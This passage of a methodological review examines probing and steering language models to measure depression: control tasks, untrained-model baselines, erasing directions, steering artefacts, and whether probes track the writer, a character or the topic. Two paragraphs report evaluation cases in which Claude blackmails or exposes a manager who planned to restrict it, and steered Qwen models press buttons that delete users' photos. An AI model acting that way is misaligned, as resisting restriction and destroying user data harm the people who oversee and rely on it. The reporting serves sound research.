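All three probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the large network could learn almost any tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because the word is easier to identify there.

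A control task for depression needs a rule that carries over to new people. Giving each participant a random score does not work, because that is the same as shuffling the labels. Researchers could instead give every word a random value and score each person by the average value of their words. A probe that predicts this meaningless score as well as it predicts the PHQ-9 can evidently build scores out of word identities. If the probe fails, the result is harder to interpret, because a few hundred people may be too few to learn the values of thousands of words. Hewitt and Liang also got higher selectivity for parts of speech when they reduced the training data.

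*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues against using selectivity as a standard because it penalises memorisation, and learning words is largely a matter of memory. A depression probe that has learned what "hopeless" usually indicates has learned something real. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task's random tags drops substantially when the language model's weights are also random, so this accuracy depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe.

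A model with random weights is also a useful baseline. It has the same layers as the real model but has never learned from text. It turns each word into a random vector, the same one every time, so before the first layer the average over a text is

(1/T) Σ n_w r_w

where n_w is how often word w appears, r_w is its random vector, and T is the number of words. A linear probe on this average is a regression on compressed word counts. It can do fairly well if depressed people use certain words more often, although the model understands nothing.

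Researchers can also fit the regression directly to word counts, without the language model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses sequences of three to five characters instead of words and gives rare sequences more weight. A small sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector, is a harder baseline to beat because it gives paraphrases similar vectors.

| Control | What it rules out if the real probe does clearly better | What could still explain the result |
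|---|---|---|
| Shuffled scores | Chance and some errors in the procedure | Word cues and shortcuts |
| Random values for words | A probe that learns any word-based rule equally well | Words that really do go with depression |
| Untrained model | Word identity and the model's layout alone | Word meanings learned in training |
| Word counts | The exact words alone | Synonyms, phrases and general tone |
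| Small sentence encoder | The sentence meaning that a small model captures | Information that the large model holds but never uses |

Depression studies have run few of these controls. Emden and colleagues compared their text embeddings with word counts, which gave much of the same improvement. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, the best embeddings only slightly outperformed the alternative features at classifying severity. Zhu and colleagues shuffled labels to test whether their symptom groups were distinct, but not to test predictions for new texts. Onysk and Huys describe neither a word-count baseline nor an untrained model for their supervised autoencoder. No published depression study appears to have used a control task or probed an untrained model.

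Researchers can also rule out word cues by choosing texts whose words do not reveal the answer. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* uses input texts without any emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues compared how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responds to statements about feeling and not feeling a given emotion. At the emotion word, early layers responded similarly to both versions. In late layers, the response to the negated version fell to nearly zero while the other stayed high. The model had therefore combined the words into a meaning, which a word count cannot do. A depression probe should pass the same test with sentences such as "I don't feel hopeless any more".

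### Erasing a direction

Even if a probe passes every control, moving the hidden states along its direction may not change what the model writes. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about emotions.

One intervention is to erase the direction. If u is a vector of length 1 along it, the edited hidden state is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

If h = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h·u = 3 and h′ = h − 3u = (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to u. A linear probe that reads only u now gives everyone the same prediction. Researchers can then ask the model to rate the severity of the texts. If its ratings become much less accurate, it may have been using u.

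If the ratings stay the same, the model may have used information from elsewhere. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this for sentiment with 3,536 short texts. The texts were paired, and each pair described the same event with a good or a bad outcome, in one of eight styles, such as formal or child-friendly. The average difference between the hidden states for good and bad versions pointed in nearly the same direction in new texts (cosine 0.953 to 0.975). But removing that direction from the difference for a single pair left 83% to 91% of its length. A model could use what remains to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, and the same may be true of depression.

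Erasing any direction might disrupt the model, so worse ratings after erasure are not conclusive either. Du and colleagues therefore compared erasing style directions with erasing random directions and directions built from shuffled labels, and found that erasing the style directions had a larger effect. For depression, researchers should also check whether the model can still rate anger and anxiety. If those ratings worsen just as much, the direction probably represents general negative feeling. No published study appears to have erased a depression direction and repeated the severity ratings.

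### Steering and the model's normal range

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state instead of removing it:

h′ = h + γv

The vector v gives the direction and γ gives the strength. A change in the output shows that the direction can influence the model, but not that the model relies on it when processing ordinary text.

Strong steering can also produce hidden states unlike any that the later layers have received. Suppose a model answers a PHQ-9 item with one of four letters, scored 0 to 3, and its average score is 1.0. If steering disrupts the model so much that all four letters become equally likely, the average rises to 1.5. Any sufficiently disruptive vector would cause this apparent increase in severity. If the average had started at 2.0, the same disruption would look like an improvement.

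Sofroniew and colleagues saw something similar in a test where Claude could blackmail a manager who planned to restrict it. Steering away from "calm" made blackmail more common. But at a strength of −0.1, or 10% of the typical length of a hidden state, the model often emailed the manager's secret to the whole company instead of using it for blackmail. The researchers call this an outlier regime. Counting only blackmail would have missed this effect.

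Steering experiments therefore need random vectors of the same length as a comparison. Tagliabue steered Qwen 2.5 models with a pain direction and offered them buttons that deleted things, such as the user's photos. Steered and fine-tuned models chose a harmful button in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. Random vectors had far less effect. In the 32-billion-parameter model, steering also left accuracy on factual questions unchanged (69% against 68.5%), so it had not simply broken the model. Even so, Tagliabue concludes that the direction disrupted the models' avoidance of harm more than it made them try to escape pain, which shows that a real steering effect can differ from what the vector's name suggests.

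### Steering the answers to a depression questionnaire

Onysk and Huys used their supervised autoencoder to steer Gemma-2-9B's answers to the PHQ-9. The autoencoder predicts the item scores as Vf + c, where f is its list of features. To raise one item by 1 and leave the other eight unchanged, they looked for a change in the features, Δf, that satisfies

V Δf = (0, …, 1, …, 0)

There are thousands of features and only nine equations, so the equations have many solutions. The researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to change only a few features.

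They applied this change to the average of two hidden states, one just after the participant's written answer and one just before the model chose a letter. The autoencoder's decoder turned the result into a target hidden state k. At the last token before the model's choice, they then took the part of k at right angles to the current hidden state h and added it:

v = k − h(k·h)/|h|²

h′ = h + γv

(If k·h was negative, they first reversed h.) They did this in one layer after another.

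They tried strengths of ±0.25, ±0.5, ±1 and ±1.5 on the validation participants, then used the two with the most robust effects, 1.5 and −0.25, on the test participants. For each of eight questions, they calculated how far the model's expected answer moved. Most answers moved both towards more severe and towards less severe symptoms, with effect sizes above 0.3, their cutoff for a small effect.

The model's answers therefore depend on the part of the hidden state that the researchers changed. But the formula for v makes it hard to tell what caused the effect. In an invented example, h = (10, 0) and k = (8, 6), so v = (0, 6). If the autoencoder would have produced (8, 5.5) without any change to the features, the symptom change contributed only 0.5 of the 6. The rest comes from imperfect reconstruction and from averaging two different tokens. The real share could be larger or smaller, and researchers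 could measure it by repeating the experiment with Δf = 0.

A strength of 1.5 also overshoots the target. In the example, h′ is (10, 9), which is 35% longer than h and 42 degrees from it, while k is 37 degrees from h. Repeating the step at successive layers could take the model further from its normal range. Onysk and Huys do not describe a comparison with random vectors, so their results cannot rule out this explanation.

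They also don't show that steering one item affects only that item. They report an item-specific change in the autoencoder's predictions, but the equation for Δf already requires the other eight predictions to stay the same. For the language model, they report how steering an item changed the answer to that item. To test specificity, they would need to steer the sleep item and then ask about every other symptom, such as appetite and self-worth. Also asking anxiety items and a question unrelated to health, with the same four answer options, would show whether the effect extends beyond depression.

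The answer letters might also explain part of the effect. In the example prompt, A always means "not at all" and D means "nearly every day". Because the steering acts just before the model picks a letter, it might make later letters more likely without changing how the model represents symptoms. Reversing the order of the answer options would test this. If the vector represents severity, the same steering should now make A more likely.

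### What the diary experiment shows

In their second study, the diary experiment, Onysk and Huys tried to influence people instead of the model. Of the 553 participants, 279 heard four happy entries and 274 heard four unhappy ones. A computer-generated voice read both sets in the same flat tone, so that only the words conveyed the mood. Participants then had three minutes to write a continuation.

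Compared with the happy group, people in the unhappy group became less happy and remembered a more negative selection of words from a list (p < 0.001 for both). Their ratings of the past two weeks shifted slightly in the same direction. This is evidence that, in people, hearing and writing a gloomy story can affect mood, memory and questionnaire answers.

Onysk and Huys used the supervised autoencoder only to score the continuations for low mood, and did not change anything inside the language model. Unhappy continuations got much higher scores, and participants whose texts scored higher also showed larger shifts in mood, memory and questionnaire answers. The researchers take this as support for their theory that a shared computational state links people's stories and feelings.

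A simpler explanation is that some people engaged more with the diary, wrote a more emotional continuation and were more affected by it. Any measure of how gloomy a text sounds might then predict the same changes. The researchers already scored the words people remembered with a sentiment classifier, and they could apply it to the continuations too.

Another part of the experiment suggests that the autoencoder's score depends more on what people write than on how depressed they are. At the end, all participants rewrote their earlier answers about mood and energy to sound more positive. Their scores fell (p = 0.004), although nothing about their last two weeks had changed. A clinic would have the same problem with patients who want to sound better than they are.

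### Steering a model to assess Reddit users

Steering can also improve a model's judgments about depression without showing that the model represents severity. In *Navigating through the hidden embedding space*, Ravenda, Raballo and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B, which tended to report symptoms where there were none. They asked it to answer 1 if a Reddit post was relevant to a given item of the BDI-II, a version of the Beck inventory, and 0 if not.

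Each item had its own vector, calculated as the average hidden state for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones. The hidden states were taken at the answer token in the middle layer. Each vector's strength was chosen on separate validation posts, with a target of getting 99% of relevant posts right.

| Steering strength | Relevant posts correct | Irrelevant posts correct |
|---|---|---|
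| None | 849 | 4,345 |
| Chosen for each item | 830 | 5,136 |
| 1 | 696 | – |
| 2 | 322 | – |

At the chosen strengths, the model correctly accepted 19 fewer relevant posts and correctly rejected 791 more irrelevant ones. At higher strengths, it rejected more and more posts that were about symptoms. The vector therefore behaves like a push towards answering 0 (irrelevant). We would expect this if most of the posts used to build it were irrelevant, as they are in the whole dataset (19,109 against 2,471), because the correct answer would then usually be 0 and the incorrect one 1. Requiring a higher probability before accepting a 1 might have had much the same effect.

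Ravenda and colleagues then had the steered model fill in the BDI-II for 80 Reddit users from their posts. It put 48.75% of them (39 people) in the right severity category, compared with 46.25% for the much larger Qwen 2.5-72B and 53.75% for the best model, Kimi K2. But 34 of the 80 users were in the severe category, so always answering "severe" would have been right for 42.5%, only five people fewer than the steered model.

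### Whose state the vector describes

A direction that responds to sadness may represent the sadness of a character in the text, the topic, or the reply that the model is about to give, rather than the sadness of the writer.

Sofroniew and colleagues investigated this for their emotion directions, which they built from stories Claude wrote about characters. These directions mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. They do not stay active throughout a text just because one person in it is sad.

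The researchers also generated dialogues in which they chose each speaker's emotion separately. The directions for the current speaker's emotions were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the user or to Claude, and the pattern was the same when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

A depression probe may therefore depend on who is speaking in the prompt. Onysk and Huys told the model that it was a human participant in a study and put the participant's written answers where the model's replies would go, which in effect made the participant the present speaker. In a therapy app, the patient is the user, so the patient is the other speaker when the model replies. A probe trained in one format could fail in the other, even on the same words.

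Token position matters for the same reason. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotions at the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude's reply. The two sets of values were only weakly related (r = 0.11) when the user's emotion differed from the one the reply called for. Values at the colon predicted the emotion of the reply better than those at the end of the message (r = 0.87 against 0.59). If the model gives gentler replies to distressed people, a probe that reads the hidden state at the colon could predict depression accurately by detecting the tone of the coming reply rather than the user's depression.

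The model's representation of a situation can also differ from the writer's feelings. In another version of the Tylenol test, the user reported feeling great, yet the direction for "terrified" was more active during the user's message at a dose of 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg.

Depression severity is harder to locate than a passing emotion, because the PHQ-9 covers two weeks of symptoms. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that would track a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. They trained a probe to distinguish 15 emotions in five kinds of dialogue. On held-out dialogues, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

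Despite this result, the model can still look up a person's emotional state when needed, instead of carrying it in every hidden state. For example, when a sentence referred back to someone described earlier as calm, the direction for "calm" became active again in later layers. Averaging over tokens might then turn many short-lived signals into what looks like a lasting state. In that case, the severity score would be a product of the averaging and the probe, as in the example at the start of this section.

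### Testing with quoted, fictional and third-person text

Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by presenting similar content in different frames. The table shows the score each kind of text should get, depending on what the probe measures.

| Text | Follows the writer | Follows the character | Follows the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A depressed person describes their own low mood | High | High | High |
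| A healthy person quotes a depressed friend | Low | High | High |
| A healthy person writes a story about a depressed character | Low | High | High |
| A depressed person writes a story about a happy character | High | Low | Low |
| A healthy person explains the symptoms of depression | Low | – | High |

The test in the fourth row is the hardest for a probe meant to measure the writer's depression. The probe can pass only if signs of that depression remain in a story about someone else. The test also requires real writers with known depression scores, because a language model told to write as a depressed person would only create another character.

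Onysk and Huys may already have the data to test whether their autoencoder measures the writer's state or that of the character being written. In their diary experiment, 285 people completed the PHQ-9 about themselves, then continued a happy or unhappy diary as its fictional author. If the autoencoder measures the writer's state, its scores for these continuations should correlate with the writers' PHQ-9 totals within each diary group. If it measures the character's, nearly all the variation in scores should be explained by which diary the writer was given. The published results can't be used to tell which is true because they combine these participants with those who wrote about their own lives.

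To separate a topic from a state, researchers also need texts about the topic in which the state is absent. Tagliabue tested a pain direction with sentences about injuries that did not hurt. These scored well below sentences about pain but above all the other controls, so the direction responded mostly to pain and slightly to injury. For depression, similar texts could describe a lost job, a bereavement or a sleepless night from the point of view of someone who is coping well.

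Third-person versions of the same sentences would show how much the scores depend on the word "I". The pain direction still separated third-person pain from controls, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, but the scores were weaker than for first-person pain. Zhu and colleagues cannot make this comparison with their current texts because they rewrote all of them in the third person. Among their happy texts, "They went shopping" had the second-highest score on the depression direction, although it describes no suffering.

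To check whether a probe confuses the patient's state with the model's own role, researchers can present the same passage once as a user's message and once as the model's reply. They can also add messages that insult or threaten the model but contain nothing about the patient's health. If the probe measures the patient's depression, its score should not change much in either test.
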